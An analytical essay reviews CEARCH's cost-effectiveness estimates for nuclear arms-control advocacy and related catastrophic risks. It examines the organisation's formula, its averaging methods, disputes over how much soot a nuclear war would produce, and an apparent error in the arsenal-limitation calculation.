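# Joel Tan and CEARCH on the Cost-Effectiveness of Reducing Nuclear War and Other Global Catastrophic Risks

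## How CEARCH compares causes

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) is a small research and grantmaking organisation in Singapore. It estimates how much good a donation to a given cause would do, and compares that with what the same money would do at one of the best global health charities. The causes it has studied range from cutting the salt in people's diets to lobbying for nuclear arms control. Its grants go mostly to health in poorer countries, but between 2022 and 2024 it also published estimates for abolishing nuclear weapons, limiting nuclear arsenals, defending the Earth against asteroids, and feeding people after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption has dimmed the sun and ruined harvests.

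Joel Tan founded CEARCH in 2022 through the incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities. Tan had worked in Singapore's civil service and then as a consultant on political, economic and policy research. He has since repeated the civil service staff's favourite joke, that they signed up for evidence-based policy-making and often end up doing "policy-based evidence-making". Charity Entrepreneurship's profile of CEARCH, *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, lists a team of two and describes grant rounds twice a year, including USD 100,000 for a Philippine group working on salt reduction. CEARCH also advises wealthy donors and other grantmakers. In *CEARCH*, its directory entry at AVPN, an Asian network of funders, it gives its focus as people in low- and middle-income countries.

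Effective altruism is a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good. In its launch post of October 2022, CEARCH argued that a new organisation was needed because the movement had arrived at its main causes by historical accident, through the influence of particular philosophers and institutes. One commenter objected that the movement's members had been looking for better causes for years. Tan replied that a thousand people assessing a thousand causes, each in their own way, would not produce comparable results, whereas one organisation using one method might be able to rank the causes. Tan also doubted that so broad a search was feasible, given how long even quick assessments took. The doubt was fair, since Charity Entrepreneurship counts 650 causes on CEARCH's longlist and only about 20 that CEARCH has researched.

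### The unit and the benchmark

CEARCH measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death, illness or injury. In its 2023 estimate for arsenal limits, CEARCH converts deaths, injuries and lost income into DALYs. It counts a death as 29.3 DALYs. To get this figure, it starts from a full healthy life expectancy of 63.69 years, assumes the victim is of median age and so has about half of that left, and makes small adjustments for age. It counts a typical lasting injury as 6 DALYs, and doubling one person's consumption for a year as 0.21.

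The benchmark comes from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that recommends a few top charities, including distributors of mosquito nets. In its early reports, CEARCH credited a GiveWell top charity with averting about 637 DALYs per USD 100,000. At 29.3 DALYs per death, that is roughly 22 deaths averted, or one for every USD 4,600.

Tan regards GiveWell as the gold standard in global health and notes that it lowers its estimates to account for goods that expire in storage, nets that nobody uses, and charities that might shift money to a weaker programme. CEARCH has less time and makes smaller deductions, so Tan guesses that its figures may be up to three times too high relative to GiveWell's. An apparent 10× could therefore be nearer 3×. The GiveWell benchmark also depends on a range of judgement calls, as GiveWell acknowledges.

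### The formula

CEARCH's headline figure is the marginal expected value (MEV), the number of DALYs that an additional USD 100,000 would avert:

**MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)**

- *t* is tractability, the share of the problem that the additional money solves.
- *p* is the probability that a benefit or cost occurs, which for a catastrophe means the probability per year.
- *m* is the moral weight, in DALYs per person affected.
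- *s* is scale, the number of people affected at any one time.
- *c* is persistence, how long the benefit lasts after discounting, expressed as a number of years like the first.

The Σ adds up every benefit and every cost, with costs as negative numbers.

In an invented example, a dam has a 1% chance per year of bursting, which would kill 50,000 people. Repairing it would prevent this for the equivalent of 20 years. The benefit is 0.01 × 29.3 × 50,000 × 20, or 293,000 DALYs. But the repaired dam would hold less water, and 5,000 farmers would certainly lose half their consumption, a loss of 1 × 0.21 × 5,000 × 20, or 21,000 DALYs. The net benefit is 272,000 DALYs. If a campaign costing USD 1 million has an 8% chance of persuading the government to repair the dam, each USD 100,000 buys 0.8% of the solution. The MEV is therefore 0.008 × 272,000, or 2,176 DALYs, which is 3.4× the benchmark of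 637.

The last step assumes that the chance of success rises in proportion to the budget. CEARCH makes the same assumption when it divides the effect of a whole lobbying campaign by its cost. A campaign that can afford only a tenth of its staff may achieve nothing, so the "marginal" cost-effectiveness here is an average over the whole budget.

Effective altruists often judge causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The formula has no separate term for neglectedness, which instead affects *t*, because money does less good in a crowded field, and *c*, because a problem that others are about to solve does not persist. CEARCH calculates persistence by reducing each future year's benefit to account for the chance that someone has reversed the solution, that the problem is going away anyway, or that humanity has already perished. It subtracts a further 0.1% a year for reasons that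 nobody can now identify.

### Combining estimates that disagree

Most of these inputs are guesses about events with little or no track record, and CEARCH usually makes each guess in two ways. An outside view estimates from how often similar things have happened, while an inside view breaks the outcome into steps and judges each one. For instance, to estimate the chance of persuading the United States government to fund a planetary-defence rocket, Tan based the outside view on how often Washington lobbyists succeed (56%), how often the planetary-defence budget rises (92% of years) and how often NASA's whole budget rises (52%). Tan's inside view, based on the rocket's cost and the Biden administration's apparent scepticism, was 10%. Tan gave the inside view little weight, and the combined estimate was 54%.

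The method of averaging also matters. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while the geometric mean multiplies n estimates and takes the nth root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. If one expert puts an event at 10% and another at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean is 1%. If the more sceptical expert drops to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.32%. Vasco Grilo, a frequent critic of CEARCH's numbers, gives nearly the same example in a comment on CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, objecting that the arithmetic mean discards the sceptic's information.

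Tan now favours the geometric mean when estimates of one true value differ because of their methods, and the arithmetic mean when the differences are real, as when a programme helps some people more than others. The rule is sensible, and it implies that CEARCH was often wrong in its early work to take weighted arithmetic averages of competing guesses about a single probability. Stan Pinsent, a researcher at CEARCH, replied to Grilo that the organisation had made the geometric mean its default some months earlier. Pinsent still wanted discretion when there are only three estimates, because one very low number can then produce more confidence than the evidence supports.

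### Three rounds and a threshold

CEARCH starts with a shallow round of one week of reading on every cause. If it estimates that the cause is at least ten times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity, it does an intermediate round of two weeks, which includes expert interviews. If the cause still meets that threshold, CEARCH does a deep round of four weeks, which may also include surveys and quantitative modelling.

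CEARCH sets the bar this high because estimates tend to fall as research deepens. It reports this from experience and attributes it to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best in a set of noisy estimates. Suppose a researcher assesses a hundred causes that are all exactly as good as GiveWell's charities, with errors of up to a factor of ten in either direction. A few will come out near 10× purely by luck.

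A threshold leaves a margin for this error but does not correct it. The threshold is also the same for every cause, although the error grows as estimates get noisier. Estimates for salt policy can draw on trials and disease statistics, while those for nuclear policy rely mostly on judgement. A tenfold margin may therefore be ample for salt policy but far too small for nuclear policy. Tan also needs part of that margin to cover a possible threefold gap between CEARCH's discounting and GiveWell's. Tan calls the threshold rough and says lack of time is the reason for using it.

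### The first results

In October 2022 CEARCH published its first three shallow estimates. Lobbying for the abolition of nuclear weapons came to 248 DALYs per USD 100,000, or about 0.4× GiveWell. Developing vaccines against fungal disease came to 1,104 DALYs, or 1.7×, and lobbying for asteroid defence came to 1,352, or 2.1×. Tan had expected fungal disease to rank first and asteroids last. He took the result as weak evidence against choosing causes by intuition.

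CEARCH estimated the expected harm from asteroids by multiplying deaths by yearly probability in each of four size classes. Nearly nine-tenths of that harm comes from asteroids between 1.5 and 10 kilometres across. A strike by one of these would kill about 3.4 billion people and has roughly a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening in a given year. CEARCH treated the problem as lasting the equivalent of only about 4.6 years, because NASA had already found some 40% of the dangerous objects and new telescopes would soon find many more. The proposed remedy is to lobby for a rocket on permanent standby. CEARCH combined a 54% chance that the lobbying succeeds, a 59% chance that the asteroid is spotted late and a 98% chance that the rocket hits it, and concluded that a USD 22.3 million effort would remove about 32% of the remaining risk.

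The cost estimate is the weak point of this analysis. Nearly all of that USD 22.3 million is lobbyists' fees. CEARCH assumes the rocket would cost about as much as NASA's Space Launch System, but it counts for only USD 593,000 because CEARCH treats a dollar of American government money as worth a tiny fraction of a dollar that could have gone to GiveWell's charities. Anyone who thinks the government would otherwise have spent the money well will get a much lower cost-effectiveness estimate. CEARCH also gives no weight to the chance that a state might turn deflection technology into a weapon. That omission is hard to defend when the natural risk is this small.

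None of the three causes came near 10×, so CEARCH's rule excluded them all from further consideration. Four months later, it reassessed nuclear war with arsenal limits instead of abolition as the solution, and estimated about 5,000×. CEARCH expects scores only to fall with more work, but that holds at best when the problem and solution stay the same. A shallow round can reject a cause because the researcher spent the week on the wrong solution.

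### Multiples from different years

Dividing a report's DALY figure by its GiveWell multiple gives the benchmark it used. For arsenal limits, 3,341,695 divided by 5,247 is 637, and the October 2022 results agree, allowing for rounding. CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024) reports 24,000 DALYs and around 30×, but the unrounded multiple is 32.9 and the benchmark is about 737. CEARCH's *Deep Report on Effective Giving in Asia* (2026) equates 8,106 DALYs with "about 10x", which implies a benchmark near 811.

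So multiples from different reports are not strictly comparable. Raising the benchmark from 637 to 737 lowers any given score by about 14%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a nuclear estimate. But it can change whether an intervention meets the threshold. One that averts 6,500 DALYs per USD 100,000 scores 10.2× on the older benchmark and 8.8× on the newer one. DALYs per USD 100,000 are the safer basis for comparison, though CEARCH's methods also changed over these years.

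### Whose lives count

All these figures depend on which people CEARCH counts. It takes a person-affecting view, counting people alive now and people who will exist in any case, but not those who would exist only because the intervention succeeded. The total view counts everyone, so the benefit of saving a life also includes that person's descendants. CEARCH puts the resulting multiplier at 6.4.

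It argues that this changes little, because the same multiplier applies to a child saved from malaria. If anything, the multiplier is larger for malaria, since birth rates are higher now than they will be at the time of any later nuclear war. The argument assumes that survivors of a catastrophe would not have unusually large families. If they did, each person who lived through a near-extinction would have many more descendants than a person saved in ordinary times, and preventing such disasters would be more cost-effective than preventing malaria. Tan has since cited a review by Pinsent as strong reason to doubt that kind of recovery.

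David Denkenberger, a researcher on food supply after global disasters, objected that the 6.4 multiplier is far too small. CEARCH assumes a constant yearly risk of extinction forever, but many people expect the risk to drop sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries and settles other worlds. Denkenberger calculated that even a 1% chance of settling the galaxy means around 10³³ expected future lives. Preventing extinction would then outweigh almost anything else, and the same multiplier would no longer apply to malaria. A commenter on Tan's *Shallow Report on Nuclear War* (2022) had raised a related concern that leaving out potential people biases the estimate for any danger that could end humanity.

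Tan replied that letting the discount rate decline barely changed the results in tests, partly because CEARCH also applies a constant discount of 0.1% a year for unknown causes. The arithmetic supports him. With that 0.1% plus a 0.06% extinction discount, which covers nuclear annihilation and leaves out AI, all future years together weigh as much as 625 present ones. With no extinction risk at all, they weigh as much as 1,000. But the disagreement then moves to two other assumptions. The constant 0.1% leaves a year ten thousand years from now with less than a twenty-thousandth of today's weight, and CEARCH also assumes that world population shrinks by 0.76% a year after 2100. These assumptions exclude the future Denkenberger has in mind, whatever happens to the risk of extinction.

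## Estimating how likely and how deadly a nuclear war is

Tan's estimate for arsenal limits, published in February 2023, begins with the expected harm from nuclear war if nobody reduces the risk. He counted each death as 29.3 DALYs and estimated how many people a war would kill, how likely a war is in a given year, and how long the risk will last. This was a shallow round, so he consulted no experts.

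### The death toll

For each of three possible wars, Tan averaged published estimates of direct deaths from the explosions and of famine deaths from nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests far from the fighting.

| War | Direct deaths | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia | 61.7 million | 5.45 billion |
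| US–China | 206 million | 5.48 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 79.8 million | 1.48 billion |
| Average, weighted by likelihood | 99.5 million | 3.12 billion |

When Tan distrusted a study, he reduced its weight, usually by a factor of ten or a hundred. For direct deaths in an India–Pakistan war, he gave full weight to an estimate of 87.5 million by Brian Toon and colleagues. He gave a tenth of that weight to a US intelligence estimate of 10.5 million and a hundredth to an estimate of 2.9 million by McKinzie and colleagues, because both were based on the much smaller arsenals of earlier decades. The combined estimate is therefore close to Toon's.

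The US–China figure is similar. Tan gave full weight to an estimate of 225 million deaths by Toon, Alan Robock and Richard Turco, who allowed for China's growing arsenal but assumed that all the warheads would hit cities. Tan gave a tenth of that weight to an estimate of 21 million based on implausibly few Chinese missiles, and a hundredth to an estimate of 207 million extrapolated from a 1961 estimate by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the three NATO–Russia estimates, which range from 34 to 100 million, received equal weight.

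The famine figures depend even more on one source. For NATO–Russia, Tan gave less weight to Xia and colleagues' estimate of more than 5 billion deaths because their scenario included attacks on China, and still less to Harwell's 1.65 billion because it lacked rigour. This left about nine-tenths of the weight on Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 5.5 billion. Rodriguez had assumed for the sake of her calculation that the science of nuclear winter was right, and warned that the expected harm could be substantially lower if it was not, but Tan did not adjust for this. He found no famine estimate for a US–China war, so he scaled the NATO–Russia one by urban density and number of warheads.

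The combined averages imply that a war between India and Pakistan accounts for nearly three-fifths of the likelihood, and the rest is divided fairly evenly between the other two wars. The total is 3.22 billion deaths, or about two in five people alive. Famine causes 97% of them, so without nuclear winter the toll would be about a thirtieth as large.

### The yearly probability

Tan combined five estimates of the chance of nuclear war per year. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

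| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Use of nuclear weapons in war | 1.4% | 1/10 |
| Lugar expert survey, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.21% | 1/100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom expert survey, 2008 | Nuclear war killing at least 1 million | 0.39% | 1/10 |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | A state's nuclear detonation killing at least one person | 0.4% | 1/100 |
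| Tan's escalation chain | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.00003% | 1/10 |

The weighted arithmetic mean of the estimates is 0.64%, which Tan reports as 0.6%. Two-thirds of that comes from the historical record, whose only case is 1945, when no other country had a bomb to retaliate with. Tan acknowledges that this biases the figure upwards.

Tan also acknowledged that only his own chain estimates the chance of a full-scale war. The other four figures cover smaller events that might not escalate, so he gave them less weight. But the average still treats them as estimates of full-scale war, even with lower weights. Tan's chain uses a 10% probability for each step of escalation. Multiplying the other four figures by 10% for each step they leave out, while keeping his weights, lowers the average to about 0.06%.

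The chain has four steps: a conventional war between two nuclear rivals, then tactical nuclear strikes, then strategic ones, then all-out nuclear war. For the first step, Tan divided the average of 1.81 wars between states per year since 1946 by the 37,056 possible pairings of 193 countries, which gives any pairing about a 0.005% chance of war per year. Multiplying that by a 10% chance for each of the three escalations, and by six pairs of nuclear rivals, gives 0.00003% a year, or about one full-scale nuclear war every three million years.

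Tan's estimate treats India and Pakistan as no more likely to fight than Bolivia and Laos. India and Pakistan went to war in 1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999, the last time after both had tested nuclear weapons. That is a rate of about 5% a year, a thousand times Tan's. He also counts each pair of countries twice, once in each direction, which halves his rate. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about such conflicts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 and a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO. Even if that 5% is spread over the two decades to 2045, it is about fifty times Tan's rate for a pair of countries.

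If the six pairs each had a 1% chance of war per year, the chain would give 0.006%, which is 200 times the earlier result but still a hundredth of 0.6%. The remaining gap comes from the three guesses of 10% and from the assumption that a nuclear war must grow out of a conventional one, which excludes accidental launches. Tan's October 2022 estimate for nuclear abolition had included accidental war between the United States and Russia, at 0.9% a year.

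The error in the chain has a limited effect on the result because Tan used an arithmetic mean, in which a number that small has almost the same effect as zero. Leaving the chain out would raise the result from 0.64% to 0.93%. With the geometric mean, which CEARCH later adopted as its default, the same five numbers and weights give 0.03%, and correcting the chain's estimate to 0.006% raises this to 0.17%. Together, the choice of average and one implausible assumption can change the probability by a factor of twenty.

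The 2024 survey is a better guide. Its median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and its median superforecaster gave 1%. That is roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Tan's figure of 0.6% is higher than both, even though it is for a war that kills three hundred times as many people. Williams and colleagues also convert forecasts from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks to yearly rates. The chance that nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least a tenth was about 0.11% a year according to 12 experts and 0.06% according to 88 superforecasters. Those forecasters had to consider wars that cause no famine, so their estimates already allow for some doubt about nuclear winter. Even so, 0.6% a year looks several times too high for a war as deadly as the one Tan describes.

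### How long the risk lasts

The largest discount for persistence is about 2% a year, for the chance that countries rebuild their arsenals after agreeing to limit them. Tan based it on how often the United States and Russia have abandoned arms control treaties already in force. He took off another 0.4% a year because populations are ageing and an older victim loses fewer years of life. The discounts for extinction and unknown causes, 0.06% and 0.1%, add little. Tan left AI out of the extinction discount because it was unclear how much extinction risk the arrival of transformative AI would create.

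With a constant population, discounts of about 2.6% a year would make the total benefit about 39 times the first year's. CEARCH's figure is 52, because the United Nations expects a larger population for the rest of this century. The October 2022 estimate assumed that only 0.1% of disarmament would be reversed each year, since no country that gave up its weapons had rebuilt them. Its figures imply a persistence of more than 370 years. The shorter persistence in the later report is the main reason Tan's estimate of the whole problem fell to about a fifth of its earlier value, even though his estimated death toll rose.

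Tan made no deduction for the possibility that arsenals will shrink without new advocacy. He had fitted a straight line to countries' stockpiles from 1945 to 2022 and found no significant trend. But the world total rose to around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and then fell by about four-fifths. A straight line fitted to a rise and a fall can easily be flat, so the test is poor evidence that stockpiles will stay at their current level.

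Using the unrounded probability, the harm from deaths is:

**3.22 billion deaths × 29.3 DALYs × 52 years × 0.64% ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ DALYs**

Injuries and lost income bring the total to 3.88 × 10¹⁰ DALYs. Tan then subtracted about 260,000 DALYs, less than 0.001% of the benefit, for the conventional wars that nuclear weapons would otherwise have deterred. He assumed that each of these wars would kill 311,000 people, the average for wars in the past century. That is low for a war between great powers, but even if each killed 80 million people, as the Second World War did, the deduction would be less than 0.2%.

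### From nuclear winter to degrees of cooling

Tan's calculation treats every large nuclear war as causing a nuclear winter, but Stan Pinsent's later work at CEARCH does not. In its intermediate report, CEARCH gave a large nuclear war a 20% chance of causing nuclear winter. It also estimated a 0.025% chance per year of an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS), a sudden loss of sunlight from any cause that cuts harvests worldwide. Nuclear winter made up over 95% of that threat, so these estimates imply a chance of large nuclear war of about 0.12% a year.

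Pinsent's 20% combines three estimates: 60%, 8.96% and 0.0355%. Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for a group that studies food supply after disasters, argued for combining them with the geometric mean of odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 60% becomes 1.5. Multiplying the three odds, taking the cube root and converting back gives 3.6%. Pinsent defended using discretion here because experts rarely state probabilities, two of the three numbers were CEARCH's own, and some scientists think nuclear winter is almost inevitable after a large war while others think it is very unlikely.

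Grilo's method is better if the three numbers are noisy readings of the same quantity. But if they stand for rival physical theories, each with a one in three chance of being true, the probability of nuclear winter is their arithmetic mean, 23%. The scientific dispute looks more like the second case, which favours Pinsent. The two were close anyway on the result that matters, the average share of humanity that famine would kill after a large war. Pinsent's figures imply 6.2%, and Grilo estimated 4.4%. Grilo's more useful suggestion was to model the amount of soot or the fall in temperature instead of whether a "nuclear winter" occurs.

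In the 2024 report, Pinsent put the chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear detonations in the United States, Russia or China at 0.0991% a year, or about 9% a century. Tan's estimate of 0.6% includes war between India and Pakistan, which makes up most of his average, while Pinsent's excludes it. Because the two estimates cover different events, the sixfold difference between them doesn't show that the risk fell.

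He then modelled the cooling from the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities (30% on average), the soot that each detonation over a city sends into the stratosphere, and how much cooling a given amount of soot causes. About 20% of these wars cool the land by at least 1°C, and 1% cool it by at least 4°C. For comparison, the coldest periods after the great volcanic eruptions of 1257 and 1815 were about 1°C colder than normal. Pinsent's earlier report also gives a figure of 20%, but as the chance of a catastrophe that would kill about 30% of humanity.

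The expected famine toll is now 75,000 deaths a year, averaged over years with and without a war, while Tan's figures imply 20 million. Leaving out India and Pakistan explains only part of the gap. Most of it comes from a much milder cooling estimate and from Pinsent's assumption that the world can usually feed itself when the cooling is mild.

Other forecasters think severe cooling is much more likely. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the 45 people who answered *If >100 offensive nuclear detonations occur in a single conflict by 2030* (2021) gave a 25% chance that global temperatures would drop by 3°C or more. Pinsent gave a 1% chance of a 4°C drop over land, which is a less extreme outcome because land cools more than the oceans. The gap is wide, but the Metaculus forecast is weak evidence because few people contributed to it and they will probably never learn whether they were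 right.

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, objected that Pinsent had understated both the likelihood of war and its size. It cited published estimates of up to 1% a year, mainly from accidental war. It also argued that countries would fire vulnerable missiles early to avoid losing them, so a war that passed 100 detonations would probably go much further. Grilo answered that the 1% refers to the launch of a weapon, which might not lead to 100 detonations in those three countries. ALLFED also wanted more weight given to forecasts from Metaculus, which put the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations at 0.3% a year. Pinsent replied that this figure covers the whole world, and that most of his experts saw India and Pakistan as one of the main sources of risk for a war that size.

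Pinsent also reran the model to see which objections mattered. The assumption about soot made more difference than ALLFED's point about escalation. In his original version, three-quarters of wars caused less than 0.66°C of cooling. Counting only wars with more than 1,000 detonations, to reflect the point about escalation, raised that figure to 1.24°C. Assuming soot levels between 10% and 100% of those predicted by Toon and colleagues raised it to 3°C.

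### The dispute over soot

Toon, Robock and their colleagues calculated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, estimated about 200,000 tonnes of soot in total. Only a small part of that would rise high enough to matter, so Pinsent reduced the figure to 4,400 tonnes. He treated 4,400 tonnes and 5 million tonnes as the ends of a plausible range, although the second is more than a thousand times the first.

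Mike Hinge of ALLFED objected that blending the two makes little sense because they differ on whether firestorms form at all. A firestorm is a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and drives smoke high into the atmosphere. The bombing of Hiroshima caused one, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not. Hinge pointed out that the Los Alamos model did not reproduce the Hiroshima firestorm. Pinsent agreed that firestorms were the central issue but found no fair way to weigh the evidence for and against them. Hiroshima was a dense, wooden city bombed in summer with little wind, so its firestorm is little evidence of what would happen in concrete cities today.

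Grilo defended the Los Alamos work. Reisner's team had later run simulations with enough fuel for a firestorm, and the share of soot reaching the stratosphere in the first 40 minutes stayed at around 6%. Hinge's best reply came from research by Tarshish and Romps on moisture. Water vapour in a smoke plume releases heat as it condenses, which lifts the plume much higher. The Los Alamos simulations left out this effect by using dry plumes, which suggests that the lower end of Pinsent's range is too low. The upper end is also questionable, because it assumes that both sides choose targets to burn as much as possible in some of the world's most crowded cities.

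Grilo also estimated famine deaths from a war of about 2,000 detonations under each side's physics. Los Alamos's results imply about 47 million deaths, Toon's imply 3.2 billion, and giving them equal weight yields 392 million. Tan's average of 3.12 billion is therefore about what one would get by accepting Toon's side completely, even though it includes many smaller wars between India and Pakistan.

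The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent study that the US Congress authorised in 2021, found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on society. Researchers know too little about how much flammable material modern cities contain and how much soot it would produce, and reasonable assumptions can lead to vastly different outcomes for the same war. The committee concluded that even a regional nuclear war would cause substantial cooling. But it also judged that countries are more likely to use about half of a large stockpile than all of it, and that military strategy would favour targets outside cities. Both judgements make the highest death tolls less likely. The committee did not assess radioactive fallout, and it recommended that researchers run the same scenarios through several climate models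 and compare the results.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. The two camps divide by employer, with university and civilian government scientists in one and weapons laboratories in the other. Pinsent suspects the university and civilian government scientists of exaggerating nuclear winter because they see it as a deterrent, while Ross suspects the laboratories of playing it down because they benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy. Both suspicions are reasonable, so motive is a poor guide to who is right about the soot. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

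## Estimating what arms-control advocacy would achieve

To turn the 3.88 × 10¹⁰ DALYs at stake into a cost-effectiveness figure, Tan had to estimate how likely a lobbying campaign is to succeed, how much harm success would prevent and what the campaign would cost. He did this for abolition in October 2022 and for arsenal limitation in February 2023. He estimated the cost-effectiveness of abolition at 0.4× GiveWell and that of limitation at about 5,000×.

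### Abolition

Tan put the chance that a campaign achieves abolition at 0.000016%, or about one in six million. For the inside view, he judged how likely each nuclear power except Israel and North Korea is to disarm if its rivals do too. He gave the United States, Britain and France 10% each, and Russia, China and India 1% each. He gave Pakistan 0.1%, because without nuclear weapons it would face a much stronger Indian army. He then multiplied these figures by a 10% chance that all the efforts succeed at around the same time, which gives one in ten trillion.

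Tan based the outside view on three precedents. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize, has never persuaded a nuclear power to disarm, so Tan gave it a success rate of zero. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 18 years to come into force, a rate of 5.6% a year, and the Biological Weapons Convention took eight, or 12.5% a year. Tan gave ICAN far more weight than the other two, which brought the average down to 0.000018%.

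Since ICAN's rate is zero, that average depends entirely on the weight given to the two conventions. The published figures imply a weight of about one millionth each. ICAN's record cannot justify weights that low, because fifteen years without a success are compatible with a chance of a few per cent. When Tan distrusted a study of war deaths, he cut its weight by a factor of a hundred at most. Cutting the conventions' weights by a factor of a hundred instead would raise the chance of abolition to about 0.16% and its score to nearly 4,000×.

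Tan estimated the cost at USD 12.5 million, midway between ICAN's spending over ten years and the cost of a ten-person team over the same period. The campaign would avert about 31,000 DALYs in expectation, or 248 per USD 100,000.

### Why Tan chose a limit of 350 warheads

In *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* (2023), Tan compared three other ways to reduce deaths from famine. The first was to limit the United States, Russia and China to about 350 warheads each, roughly China's arsenal at the time. He assumed that each side in a US–Russian war would otherwise fire about 1,200, so the limit would cut the smoke by 71%. The second was to persuade Russia to aim at military targets instead of cities, which would cut the smoke from 19.9 to 8.8 million tonnes, or by 56%. The third, food measures, could in principle prevent all the famine, but Tan guessed they would cost orders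 of magnitude more. He thought limits and a change of targeting would both cost governments little or nothing, and he chose limits because they would cut the smoke more.

Tan left the chance of success out of this comparison because all the options seemed similarly difficult, but his later figures contradict that. He gives a 0.1% chance of persuading Russia to accept limits and a 0.0000021% chance of persuading all three governments to do so, yet only Russia would have to change its targeting. Limits may still be the better goal, because a promise about targeting is nearly impossible to verify and easy to reverse, but Tan had no estimate to show this.

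### The chance of success and the cost

Tan calculated the outside view by dividing the number of years in which governments signed arms treaties by the number of years they spent negotiating them. Talks on chemical weapons began in 1981 and the two superpowers signed in the thirteenth year, which gives a rate of 7.7%. Talks on biological weapons took four years, which gives 25%. Tan gave more weight to nuclear treaties and arrived at 17%.

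That 17% is the chance that one year of talks ends in a signature, but Tan used it as the chance that a ten-year campaign succeeds. Ten years of talks at 17% a year would give an 84% chance of a signature, which would make his estimate too low. His own reservations are weightier, and they suggest it is too high. Governments tend to open talks when agreement already looks possible, and an outside campaign would first have to persuade them to talk.

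For the inside view, Tan started from a ceiling of 10% for any policy campaign and lowered it to 1% because all three governments see nuclear weapons as useful. He then adjusted for each country:

- **United States, 0.7%.** Its allies in eastern Europe might take talks with Moscow as a sign of weakening commitment.
- **China, 0.3%.** Arms control usually requires more openness than China allows.
- **Russia, 0.1%.** The war in Ukraine is wearing down its conventional forces, which may make it rely more on nuclear ones.

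Multiplying the three gives 0.0000021%, or about one in 48 million. Tan trusted this more than the outside view, and his published figures imply that he gave it ten times the weight:

**(17% + 10 × 0.0000021%) ÷ 11 ≈ 1.5%**

The inside view therefore barely affects the answer, even though it has ten-elevenths of the weight. If Tan had judged success impossible, the result would still be 1.5%.

Tan's cost of USD 17.6 million is again an average of two figures. One is ICAN's estimated spending of about USD 20.1 million over the ten years from its founding to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. The other is the USD 15 million it would cost to employ thirty staff for ten years at USD 50,000 a year each. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that ICAN's work produced, so ICAN's budget is a poor guide to the cost of getting a treaty that three of them would sign.

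A comparison with the whole field also suggests that 1.5% is generous. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors by Christian Ruhl (2023), puts philanthropic funding for nuclear security at about USD 30 million a year. That would pay for 17 campaigns of the size Tan describes. If success rises in proportion to the budget, as CEARCH assumes, the field should have about a one in four chance per decade of securing a three-way limit of 350. Those odds are hard to believe, even though much of the money goes to research and dialogue instead of lobbying. Tan suspected that his estimate of the chance of success was up to ten times too high.

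### A missing factor of two

A limit of 350 warheads would cut the number used in a war between great powers by about two-thirds, since each side fires 1,000 to 1,100 in Tan's scenarios. His death tolls imply that such wars account for about 72% of expected deaths and that war between India and Pakistan accounts for the rest. Two-thirds of 72% is 48%, which is Tan's figure for the share of harm that the limit would prevent.

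A 1.5% chance of preventing 48% of the harm solves about 0.7% of the problem. Spread over USD 17.6 million, that is roughly 0.00004 per USD 100,000. Tan's published figure is 0.00009, which is what the calculation gives without the 48%:

| Calculation | Share solved per USD 100,000 | DALYs per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.00009 | 3,341,695 | 5,247× |
| Rebuilt without the 48% | 0.000086 | about 3.3 million | about 5,200× |
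| Rebuilt with the 48% | 0.000041 | about 1.6 million | about 2,500× |

The summary in Tan's spreadsheet, *Marginal Expected Value of Lobbying for Arsenal Limitation to Mitigate Nuclear War*, has the same headline result as the report. The omission is an inference from the published figures, but the match is close enough that it is the likely explanation. Correcting it halves the score but leaves it far above CEARCH's threshold of 10×.

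### The dispute over averaging

A few days after the report appeared, David Denkenberger raised a much larger problem in a comment. The outside and inside views differ by a factor of about eight million, and he argued that estimates so far apart should be combined using a geometric mean. With equal weights, the result is 0.006%. With Tan's preference for the inside view, it is about 0.00001%, and Denkenberger thought that limitation would then be much less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. Vasco Grilo later calculated that it would be 3.12% as cost-effective.

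Tan had called his result robust because lobbying would still be more cost-effective than GiveWell if its chance of success were a thousand times lower. Grilo's version uses the same two estimates and weights but lowers that chance about 170,000-fold. By March 2024 Tan had come to favor the geometric mean for cases like this, and he described the report as out of date.

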